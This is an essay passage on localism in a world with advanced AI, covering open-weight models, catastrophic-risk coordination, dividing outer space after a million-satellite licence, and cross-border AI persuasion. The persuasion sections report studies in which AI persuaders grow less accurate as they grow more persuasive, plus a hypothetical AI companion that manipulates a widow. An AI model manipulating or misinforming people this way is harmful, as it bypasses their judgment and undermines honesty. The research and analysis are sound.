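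Open weights also help people defend themselves. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that can't afford an expensive service, or doesn't want to send its data to a foreign company, may benefit from a model it can run itself. A criminal who attacks the hospital could use the same model, and may live in a different community. If Moonshot's government allows the release, no other community can prevent it, though each can restrict the model's use at home.

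Keeping powerful models closed may only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, cites a report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best models. A few months may be enough to repair important systems if someone warns their owners, but every country with a capable developer would have to agree to a permanent restriction.

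Suppose that publishing a new biological tool for medicine would save 100,000 lives a year but add a 0.01 per cent chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people. The expected deaths from the disaster, also 100,000 a year, would equal the lives saved. A community with many sick people might want to publish. Another might refuse any gamble with a billion lives, or might count the descendants those people would never have. Better estimates would not remove this disagreement, and if one community publishes the tool, it becomes available to both.

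Letting each laboratory decide whether to publish dangerous research makes publication more likely, even when they all mean well. Suppose twenty laboratories discover the same dangerous result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one publishes it. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the "unilateralist's curse". Requiring all twenty to agree before any could publish would nearly remove the danger, but a single overcautious laboratory could then hold back a harmless cure. Somebody therefore has to choose a voting rule, and that rule will favour either safety or medical progress.

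### Who bears the cost

Careful communities have good reason to pay careless ones to become safer. In the earlier example, cutting ten communities' yearly risk of causing a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent each lowers the overall yearly chance of disaster by about 8 percentage points. If a disaster costs each community $1 trillion, this saves each one more than $80 billion a year on average. Rich communities should therefore be willing to fund safer laboratories in poor ones, but they may not be, judging by the smallpox campaign, which nearly failed for lack of foreign money. Generous payments can also reward a community for being dangerous, or for pretending to be.

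A rule that every community accepts can still burden some more than others, and not only financially. A ban on a line of research takes little from a community that never wanted it, but may take away the main hope of one whose people suffer from a rare disease. More supervision is a smaller loss for a community that has always been closely supervised than for one founded to escape the police. Technical advice cannot show how much one community's lost privacy is worth compared with another's lost medicine.

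Buterin proposes making people legally liable for harm done with AI, starting with its users. He would consider extending this to anyone whose equipment an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, to give owners a reason to secure their machines. Liability could work well for ordinary hacking, but it would be much weaker against a disaster that bankrupts everyone responsible or kills the people who would sue.

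### Technologies that favour defence

Localists can reply that people could also change the balance between attack and defence, which Bostrom treats as something they must police. This is the idea behind Buterin's "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to destroy, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that decentralised and liberal societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects fighting and eventually rule by the strongest when it is hard.

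In this calculation, better defence has a great advantage over rules about conduct because it works without the careless communities' cooperation. Suppose that vaccines, clean air and secure computers stop nine in ten potential disasters from spreading beyond where they began. The total yearly risk from the 200 communities at 0.1 per cent would then be 2 per cent, even if none of them changed its behaviour. In the world with ten careless communities, the total would fall from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent.

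Buterin illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, but buildings already filter their air, and people carry cheap devices that detect the infection. No one is forced to take precautions, but most people wear a mask if the device finds the virus nearby and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months.

In an invented example, each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. Filtered air cuts this by 40 per cent, to 1.5, and the masks and testing cut it by another 40 per cent, to 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks. A neighbouring community that did nothing would still have a large epidemic. Each infected traveller from there would lead to about ten cases in the protected community, counting the traveller, before the chain died out. The neighbour's choice would still affect the protected community, but the effect might be small enough to leave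 the choice to the neighbour.

Computer security could return even more fully to local control. The newer cryptographic standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the weaknesses found in 2026, so a community can replace its own systems without anyone's permission. After that, knowledge of how to break the old systems matters much less, though someone may have recorded the community's earlier messages and could still decrypt them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

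Someone has to pay for these defences. A vaccine design or piece of software that everyone can copy freely is a public good, so Buterin wants better ways to fund such work, preferably without a central planner. Communities that funded defences together would still need a shared institution, but it would not have to monitor anyone.

The strategy also takes time. Buterin argues in an earlier essay that people can often use the next generation of technology to solve problems caused by the last, as they did with urban smog. A disaster that killed most people in a month would leave no time for that. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, but says this doesn't solve cases where attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Buterin concedes part of the point, and would support temporarily cutting the world's computing power if liability proved too weak against advanced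 AI.

Defences against nuclear attack are unlikely to make nuclear weapons a matter each community can settle for itself. Such defences may never be good enough, and one that only one side had could increase the danger. Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable once each superpower could strike back after an attack. A country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival, expecting this, might attack before the defence was ready. Communities would have to agree on who may build such defences as well as who may keep the weapons.

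## Claims on space and shared resources

A community that dislikes its neighbours' weapons or treatment of digital minds may want to move further away, as it could in Alexander's archipelago. The empty islands there also help people who never leave, because a government treats its members better when they could sail off and found a rival than when every island already has an owner.

On Earth, states claim nearly all the habitable land. Five thousand dissenters whom no existing community wants would have to buy territory from one of those states, which could refuse or insist on a veto over their laws. If every state refused, the dissenters would have a right to leave but nowhere to go. The largest unclaimed areas are the high seas, Antarctica (where a treaty has frozen the claims) and outer space.

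No single community can write the rules for claiming space or other shared resources, because a property claim is mainly a demand that outsiders keep off. Suppose one community awards an asteroid to the first crew to land on it, and another awards it to the first company to register its orbit. They could both apply their laws correctly and still recognize different owners. Having no rule would also settle the question, in favor of whoever gets there first and can hold on to the asteroid.

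In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick questions how much a first arrival can claim under John Locke's theory that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars owns that plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. He limits such claims mainly through a condition adapted from Locke, that taking something must not leave others worse off. But communities may disagree about what counts as worse off and whose losses to include.

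### What space law settles

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the parts of geostationary orbit directly above them, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground, but other governments rejected the claim.

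The ban leaves it unclear whether a company may own what it digs up. Supporters of mining compare space to the high seas, where nobody owns the water but fishers own their catch. The United States adopted this position in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The comparison is weaker for a small asteroid, because a company that mines all of it has taken the territory as well as the resources.

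The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up an international regime for mining once mining becomes feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special attention to poorer countries. Only 17 countries remain in the agreement since Saudi Arabia withdrew. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the countries best able to mine the Moon have not promised to share the benefits.

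The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding political commitments, in 2020, and around sixty countries had signed by early 2026. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and that countries may announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with the operating country before entering. The zones are supposed to be temporary and no larger than necessary. But the Moon has only a few ridges with almost constant sunlight near craters that may hold ice, and a safety zone around the best of them could work much like ownership. China and Russia have not signed and plan a lunar base of their own.

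Space law also makes it hard to found a new community. A country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard them, and it must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. Colonists on Mars would therefore remain under the law of the country that registered their ship. An archipelago of communities needs unclaimed land, and the treaty keeps Mars unclaimed, but it gives settlers no way to make part of the planet their own.

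### Filing for an orbit

People already compete for orbits around the Earth. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the register of radio frequencies and the orbits in which satellites use them. Governments file on behalf of operators, and for most frequencies earlier filings have priority, so operators with later filings have to coordinate with those ahead of them to avoid interference.

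Filing costs little compared with building satellites, so governments file for more than anyone is likely to launch. *One Million (Paper) Satellites* (2023), by Andrew Falle and colleagues, counted filings for over a million satellites in the previous few years, including one from Rwanda for about 327,000. To discourage excess filings, the ITU requires an operator to start using its frequencies within seven years of filing. Since 2019 it has also required operators of large constellations to launch 10 per cent of their satellites within two years of that deadline, half within five and all within seven, or lose part of their claim.

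In late December 2025, China filed for about 200,000 satellites, most of them in two constellations of 96,714 each. A few weeks later, SpaceX asked the US government for permission to fly about one million.

### A million data centres

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites because they use radio. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company wanted to launch up to one million solar-powered satellites, which would do computing for AI at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres and send the results down. SpaceX called this a first step towards a civilisation that can use the sun's full power. It also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines for launching satellites and the bond that operators forfeit if they miss them. The public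 had until 6 March to object.

The American Astronomical Society petitioned against the plan, as did Viasat and Amazon's Kuiper Systems, which run or are building their own satellite networks. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a review of the effects on the atmosphere and the night sky as well as on radio. In its March response, SpaceX (2026) welcomed NASA's suggestions about debris and collisions, but dismissed Viasat and Amazon as "would-be SpaceX competitors" and argued that the US law requiring environmental reviews did not apply.

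The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines the FCC set.

| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The intervals of seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years match the ITU's. The licence runs for 15 years from the first working satellite, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use radio only for backup and emergencies. If they interfere with other signals, SpaceX must stop transmitting until it fixes the problem, and it cannot demand protection from interference by others.

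Other conditions are looser or unfinished. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, reports that the FCC required no bond. It limited the satellites to altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres but accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometres, although the company plans to put nearly all the satellites higher. It also postponed deciding whether SpaceX may leave some dead satellites in high orbits or orbits around the sun, where they would not burn up in the atmosphere. Canales discloses having worked for Viasat.

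About 16,000 satellites now orbit the Earth, up from roughly 5,000 in 2019, according to International Astronomical Union figures in *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026). Other counts of working satellites range from 14,500 in July to nearly 20,000 in December. Starmind would multiply any of these figures by at least 50. In Information Age's *How Elon Musk's 1 million AI satellites would impact the sky* (2026), the astronomer Michael Brown calculates that if each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch about 500 a day and dispose of as many.

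This may well not happen on such a scale. SpaceX's goal for computing in orbit would take thousands of launches a year, but Canales counts only about 145 a year that regulators have so far approved or cleared for its Starship rocket. He expects a pilot fleet at most. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that the plan was "a fantasy", partly because getting rid of heat is hard in a vacuum (ABC News, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, 2026). But Starlink, the company's internet network, already has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, and even a tenth of Starmind would be far larger than any satellite network flown so far.

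### Who was affected and who decided

Satellites at these altitudes pass over most of the world. Gulf Times' *A million satellites?* (2026) reports an estimate by University College London researchers that a million of them could raise emissions from launches and re-entries to 70–150 times current levels, possibly affecting ozone and climate. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham warns that a failure rate of 1 per cent could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit every year. Each one could hit another and scatter fragments that hit more. If these collisions multiplied faster than the debris fell back to Earth, some orbits would become unusable for everyone, including countries that have not launched anything yet. Brown expects hundreds of Starmind satellites to be above the horizon everywhere on Earth, brighter in the early evening than any star.

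A single bureau of the US radio regulator, the FCC, made the decision. The FCC held that launch emissions were outside its remit and that concerns about satellites burning up were speculative. It also treated astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. In the fuel example, this would be like a regulator setting s to zero because its job is to prevent radio interference. The FCC found that the plan would serve the public interest, evidently meaning the American public's interest, by advancing "American leadership in space and artificial intelligence" (quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*).

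The FCC can argue that an agency should not invent powers that legislators never gave it. People outside the United States may also gain if moving data centres into orbit makes computing cheaper or relieves power grids on the ground. But nobody was responsible for comparing these gains with the losses. The same gap had already appeared in July, when the FCC approved a test satellite carrying an 18-metre mirror, which the company Reflect Orbital built to sell sunlight at night. The agency had received more than 1,800 comments, and it replied that optical problems were not its concern, according to Randolph (2026), *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*. Reflect Orbital hopes to launch about 50,000 such satellites. Olivier Hainaut of the European Southern Observatory calculated that they could make the night sky three to four times brighter worldwide.

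This result follows from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for authorising its own companies. Countries must pay "due regard" to one another's interests and consult if they expect to cause harmful interference, but no body can overrule them. In 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites, and the United States replied that there had been no significant danger. Pultarova (2026) reported in *Pollution and collision risks* that, by December 2026, opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the Starmind approval.

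A refusal would have had its own problem, because China has also filed for low orbits and each government can tell itself that restraint would only leave them to the other. Some lawyers argue that filling a band of orbits with satellites amounts to appropriating it by use, which Article II forbids. If they are right, each country has a reason to fill orbits before a court or a treaty confirms that doing so is illegal.

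### The first-mover argument

Later claims may involve far more than low orbit. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and about 20 trillion times as much as people use. Human energy use would match the sun's output after about 44 doublings. If it doubled every 25 years or so, as the economy does at today's growth rate, this would take more than a thousand years. The doublings might come much faster if AI and robots could build more AI and robots without waiting for human workers.

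A small lead could then become a very large one. This could happen if two communities' space industries started at the same size and grew at the same rate until nothing was left to claim, but one started a year earlier.

| Time for industry to double | Share taken by the community that starts a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% |
| 1 year | 67% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a further reason to expect a runaway lead in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. But if more output buys more AI researchers and workers, who speed up growth, the ratio widens. For example, suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 5 per cent a year and one of size 2 at 10 per cent, and each growth rate keeps rising in proportion to the economy's size. After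 eight years the smaller economy has reached about 1.7 and the larger one 10. A country could gain such a lead without attacking anyone or breaking a law, and other countries may then be unable to stop it from taking the resources in space.

The resources at stake might extend well beyond the sun. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg work out how a civilisation could dismantle Mercury to build solar collectors and use about six hours of the sun's output to launch probes towards billions of galaxies. Probes that set off first would arrive first and could copy themselves on arrival, so later probes would reach galaxies that were already occupied.

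Each step is open to doubt. No factory doubles itself in a year, let alone a month. Bacteria copy themselves in minutes, so physics allows fast copying. But mines, launch sites and permits may not keep up with clever software, and the gap between Starmind's launches and its own targets is a small example. A lead in AI is also not the same as a lead in industry. If industry doubled yearly, a lead of four to seven months, which is what the best models have over open-weight ones, would give the first mover a share of between 56 and 60 per cent. That is a big advantage but leaves plenty for others.

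Rivals would also react. Early space industry depends on launch pads and thin solar panels that other countries could destroy, so the leading country might have to share to avoid attack, or might start a war by refusing. Reaching a distant place also wouldn't guarantee control over it, because a probe in another galaxy could not get new orders from home for millions of years, and its descendants might not care which government had sent it.

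The doubts make a total grab less likely, but there is still a case for agreeing on rules early. For simplicity, let the value of a share of space be its square root, so that the first half matters more than the second. Two evenly matched rivals who race for everything each expect a value of 0.5, since each has half a chance of getting all of it. A guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each, so both should prefer to split it. A rival that thinks its chance of winning is above 71 per cent would rather race. A community that wants as many happy minds as possible may value resources in proportion to their amount, and it would rather race as soon as its chance passed 50 per cent. Even if rivals agreed to a split, the agreement might not hold, because any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

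### Five ways to divide it

Even rivals who want a deal need a rule for dividing space. People already use or have proposed several, each based on a different idea of fairness.

| Rule | Existing or proposed example | Idea of fairness behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Most ITU filings | Those who take the risk and do the work deserve the result |
| Equal shares | Orbital positions that the ITU reserves for every country | Nobody made space, so everyone has the same claim |
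| Auction | Sales of radio frequencies by governments | Resources should go to whoever values them most, and the public should be paid |
| Reserve for later | The Moon Agreement's postponed mining regime | People who cannot take part yet should not lose their chance |
| Division by distance | *Stratified Utopia* | Each set of values should get the resources it cares about most |

A first come, first served rule lets people divide resources without first agreeing on who deserves what. But it rewards the ability to get there first as much as effort, and many countries were poor or under colonial rule when others built their first rockets. It also rewards people for claiming things they don't intend to use. Tonga filed for sixteen orbital positions in the late 1980s, kept six after others objected, and earned money by renting them out. Some people considered this speculation, while others thought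 a small country was for once playing by the large countries' rules.

Dividing resources equally requires choosing whether to give equal shares to countries or to people. The ITU guarantees every member country a position in geostationary orbit and frequencies to use there. An equal share per country gives each citizen of Tuvalu more than 100,000 times as much as each citizen of India. An equal share per person corrects this, but gives almost nothing to small communities with their own ways of life, which an archipelago is meant to protect.

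An auction gives resources to whoever will pay most, which depends on wealth as well as need. Dividing the proceeds equally would partly meet this objection, since people who were outbid would still be paid. The harder problem is that the price would be low. Hardly anybody today would pay much for a galaxy that their descendants could reach only after millions of years, so a patient billionaire might buy thousands of them for little money. Later generations might regard the sale as theft, even though it was voluntary and efficient by today's preferences.

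Waiting to use the most distant parts of space would lose little of what people could eventually reach. Cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach, but Ord estimates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of what is reachable. Waiting ten thousand years would lose about two parts in a million. Closer to home, delay can deny people things they need now. In *How Much of the Solar System Should We Leave as Wilderness?* (2019), Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan propose using no more than one-eighth of the solar system. They calculate that if use grew by 3.5 per cent a year, people would reach that limit in about 400 years and exhaust the rest in another 60. Some communities would value such wilderness for itself, while others would rather use the rock to build homes.

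Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) describes a future in which resources are divided by distance. People with "mundane" values, who want good human lives in familiar surroundings, get the resources near Earth. People with "exotic" values, such as filling the universe with the happiest minds possible, get the distant galaxies. This division is attractive because the two groups want different things. Suppose one community gets 90 per cent of its satisfaction from the solar system and 10 per cent from all other stars, while another cares only about how many stars it has. If the first takes the solar system and the second takes everything else, the first gets 90 per cent of what it wants and the second gets nearly 100 per cent. Splitting every region equally would give each 50 per cent.

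The bargain works badly between groups that want the same region. Many ways of life are attached to the same few places on Earth, and two exotic communities may both want the distant galaxies, one to fill them with minds and the other to keep them empty. Religious communities might object to being called mundane and given the space nearby. Distance would not remove moral objections either. Someone who believes that digital minds can suffer has no reason to stop caring about those a billion light years away. Nobody could inspect such places or answer a call for help in time, so any minimum rule would have to go out with the first probes. Coordinated spending on distant civilisations, which Forethought favours, could also conflict with handing out galaxies to separate owners.

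### Shares for digital minds and future people

Every rule for dividing space needs a list of claimants, and the list may matter more than the rule. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are reachable, or between two and three for each person alive. If each new digital mind also received a share, communities would make copies to collect galaxies, as they would to collect votes. If digital minds received nothing, a being with as much to gain as any human would be excluded because of when or how it was made.

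Fixing the list on a certain date stops the copying but leaves out everyone born later, who could get a share only from a parent or a benefactor. Families with many children would leave each child a smaller share than families with one, and a community that regards children as a gift to the world might think this punishes it for its values.

Including everyone who will ever live raises a different problem, because the division affects who will live. A community that plans to fill certain galaxies with trillions of people could claim the galaxies on behalf of those people, who will exist only if the claim succeeds. A rival that wants to keep the same galaxies as wilderness has no future residents to count. Some moral views hold that creating happy people makes the world better, while others hold that nobody loses anything by never being born. Choosing how to count future people would therefore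 settle much of this dispute before the division began.

Temporary rights might avoid some of these mistakes. A community could hold an asteroid for a century and then return it to be allocated again, much as Starmind's licence lasts 15 years. People born in the meantime would have a say in the next allocation, as would digital minds if communities had by then agreed that they matter. But few settlers would build a city on a lease that strangers could decline to renew, and a colony around another star could ignore the expiry date. Leases suit orbits and mines near Earth, where someone can still enforce them.

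## Persuasion across borders

A community that keeps its neighbours off its land can still lose control of its future if those neighbours can change what its members want. Suppose a valley with 10,000 voters bans casinos by 5,200 votes to 4,800. A resort town across the border would earn more without the ban, so it uses an AI to talk to the valley's voters one at a time. If the AI changes the minds of 201 supporters of the ban, the valley will repeal it by 5,001 votes to 4,999.

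Localism gives no grounds for calling this a loss, because it starts from a community's values, and the valley followed its own procedure and did what most of its voters wanted. The fuel example has the same gap, because it treats the amount each community prefers to burn as fixed. The valley's own AI doesn't protect it either, because an intent-aligned assistant does what its users want and will help build casinos once they want them.

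Outsiders have long changed what people want, and some of those changes were improvements. Campaigners against slavery, for example, wrote to people far beyond their own countries. A community that no outsider could influence would have to discover all its mistakes by itself. Localists therefore need to distinguish influence that helps a community decide from influence that takes the decision away from it.

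### Argument, manipulation and cultural influence

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. But someone can also exploit a gambler's habit or a widow's loneliness without lying, so manipulation is better understood as influence that bypasses a person's judgment, whereas argument works through it.

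Much of the influence that crosses borders is ordinary and cultural. People pick up their neighbours' music, slang and ideas about a good marriage, often without anyone trying to convince them. Communities that could see one another would influence each other a great deal in this way.

One rough test is whether the influence would last if the audience learned who sent the message, what the sender wanted and how the sender chose the words. A sound argument about casinos and jobs would still persuade people, and a taste for foreign music would usually last too. A fake neighbour on the valley's online forum would lose most of their influence once people knew that the resort had invented them.

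The test is less conclusive in other cases. Suppose the resort's AI says openly who is paying for it and makes thirty true statements about jobs and tax revenue, but never mentions addiction. Lawyers and advertisers do this every day, and every statement can be checked. But nobody can check thirty statements in fifteen minutes, so the voter mostly has to trust them.

An easier case is an AI companion that comforts a widow for a year and then mentions that it rather likes the casino plan. If she found out that the resort had designed the friendship for this purpose, she would feel betrayed, even if everything the companion told her was true.

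A popular foreign drama in which every happy family has one child might lower the birth rate in a community that values large families. This is cultural influence if the writers were only describing life at home, but it is probably manipulation if a ministry commissioned the series to shrink its neighbour's population. Viewers can't tell the difference, so a community that wants to know whether it is being manipulated needs information about the sender that may be available only in the sender's country.

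Alexander's UniGov sends a teacher to every child. She tells the children who she is, and they can later check what she told them, so she easily passes the test for manipulation. Some parents would still consider her the most dangerous influence in their children's lives. A community's objection to a message is therefore poor evidence that the message is manipulative.

### What the experiments measured

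*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain on how far conversations with AI change political views. In total, 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual made fairly little difference. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on which strategy to use made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive.

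These methods worked mainly by packing conversations with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Developers can also tune small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The resort could therefore run its campaign without a leading AI company's permission.

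In a Nature paper, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with an AI could change voters' views before real elections. In the United States, 2,306 people each talked with an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers had told the AI to be respectful and stick to facts, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the AI that supported Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

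The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. The AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points in both countries, in samples that Scientific American puts at about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Perhaps American voters had already heard so much about both candidates that little could surprise them. In the United States, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) warned that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful.

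*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much more their views moved than the views of people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

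| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

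AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults discussed real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, people who talked with a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

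A foreign campaign could therefore disrupt a community without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 people in the valley have always disliked the casino ban but never done anything about it. If talking with the resort's AI made each of them 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition against it, the petition would gain about 200 signatures, and the valley might have to vote on the ban again.

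### How long it lasts and who is doing it

Most of the change fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 Science study, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. A single conversation just before a vote could therefore matter more than one a year earlier, and a campaign to change a community's values permanently would probably need repeated conversations.

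Covert persuasion has so far looked weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their existing view of a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. The experiment covered only one policy, and people may not have discussed it much.

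Reaching people is the main obstacle. A million conversations of 14 minutes would take about 233,000 hours, which would cost nearly £33 million at the £140 an hour that the 2026 study paid its canvassers. AI removes most of that cost, but someone must still persuade a million strangers to talk to a machine about politics for that long, and the researchers paid their participants. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that although every campaign and intelligence agency can now use very persuasive AI, there is no evidence that it has worked outside studies. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since people running a successful covert campaign would try to leave no evidence.

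None of these experiments tested persuasion by a foreign government. The researchers designed the conversations, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. In the Nature experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists reports of state-linked actors using AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. These reports show attempts, but they don't measure how many people changed their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that persuasion experiments have not tracked how often models use manipulative techniques. The results so far are therefore better evidence of how strongly AI can argue than of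 how well it can manipulate.

### Defaults that travel

AI can also spread values when nobody is running a campaign. More than a billion people use AI, and most of the models they use come from companies in the United States and China. Someone may ask a chatbot whether to move an ageing father into a care home, how strictly to punish a teenager, or whether to leave an unfaithful husband. Any useful answer has to weigh duty against independence, and refusing to answer implies that such matters are private. The company that trained the model either chose how it would respond or left that to the training data, and the resulting answers reach people in thousands of communities.

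People may resist an AI's answers less than a neighbour's advice. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

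McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots recommended candidates to Americans before the November elections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best AI, the AI's makers could still favor one side by choosing which positions it will argue for.

Kalla's result suggests that a slight slant does little harm. But that slant concerned one policy for eight weeks, while a model's defaults affect its answers on almost everything, for years, and some of its users are children who have not yet formed a view to defend. No experiment has run long enough to measure this. Even a small effect could matter, because a model pushes all its users the same way, whereas rival advertisers partly cancel each other out. If one model moved a billion users by 1 percentage point on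 a single question, that would be 10 million people. Nozick's filter device depends on communities trying different things, and communities that took their everyday advice from the same few models might slowly become more alike without anyone choosing it.

Localists can reasonably reply that each community could adjust a model to its own values. Open-weight models make this possible even without the maker's help. But small communities may lack the skill to do it well, and some of the original model's tendencies will probably remain. Someone within the community also has to choose the settings. A father and daughter may disagree about whether she should go to university, and an assistant that follows the community's settings may favor his view even when she is the one asking.

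### Filters and the right to leave

AI could also protect a community by reading everything that arrives and blocking whatever might corrupt its members. Alexander's UniGov already keeps out unwanted media, and a capable AI could do this far more thoroughly, even removing single sentences from a cousin's letter.

Letting communities block outside persuasion conflicts with the right of exit. Members can choose to leave only if they know that other places exist, what life is like there, and that someone would take them in. A protective community would most want to block this information, because to those inside, an honest account of a freer life looks much like an attempt to lure people away.

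*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) sorts possible worlds by how open communities' borders are to people and ideas, and by how strong their cultures are. The stronger a culture is, the better it passes its values on to children and newcomers.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cultures | "Meta-dystopian enclosure": communities last, but their members can't leave or learn of alternatives | "Meta-utopian uplift": people and ideas move freely and communities stay distinct |
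| Weak cultures | "Cultural collapse": communities lose their character and nothing arrives to renew them | "Monocultural takeover": one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

Localists want both strong cultures and open borders. In a passage of Ramsahoye's paper, Aaron Aggarwal describes an obstacle to this, the symmetry problem. The defences that stop one culture from taking over also trap members, suppress dissent and prevent people from learning that their community is wrong about something, but removing them allows the takeover. Competition could make this worse, since a community that would rather stay open may have to close if its neighbours become persuasive enough. Aggarwal thinks the solution is a defence that blocks some influences and lets others through, but he leaves open whether anyone can build one.

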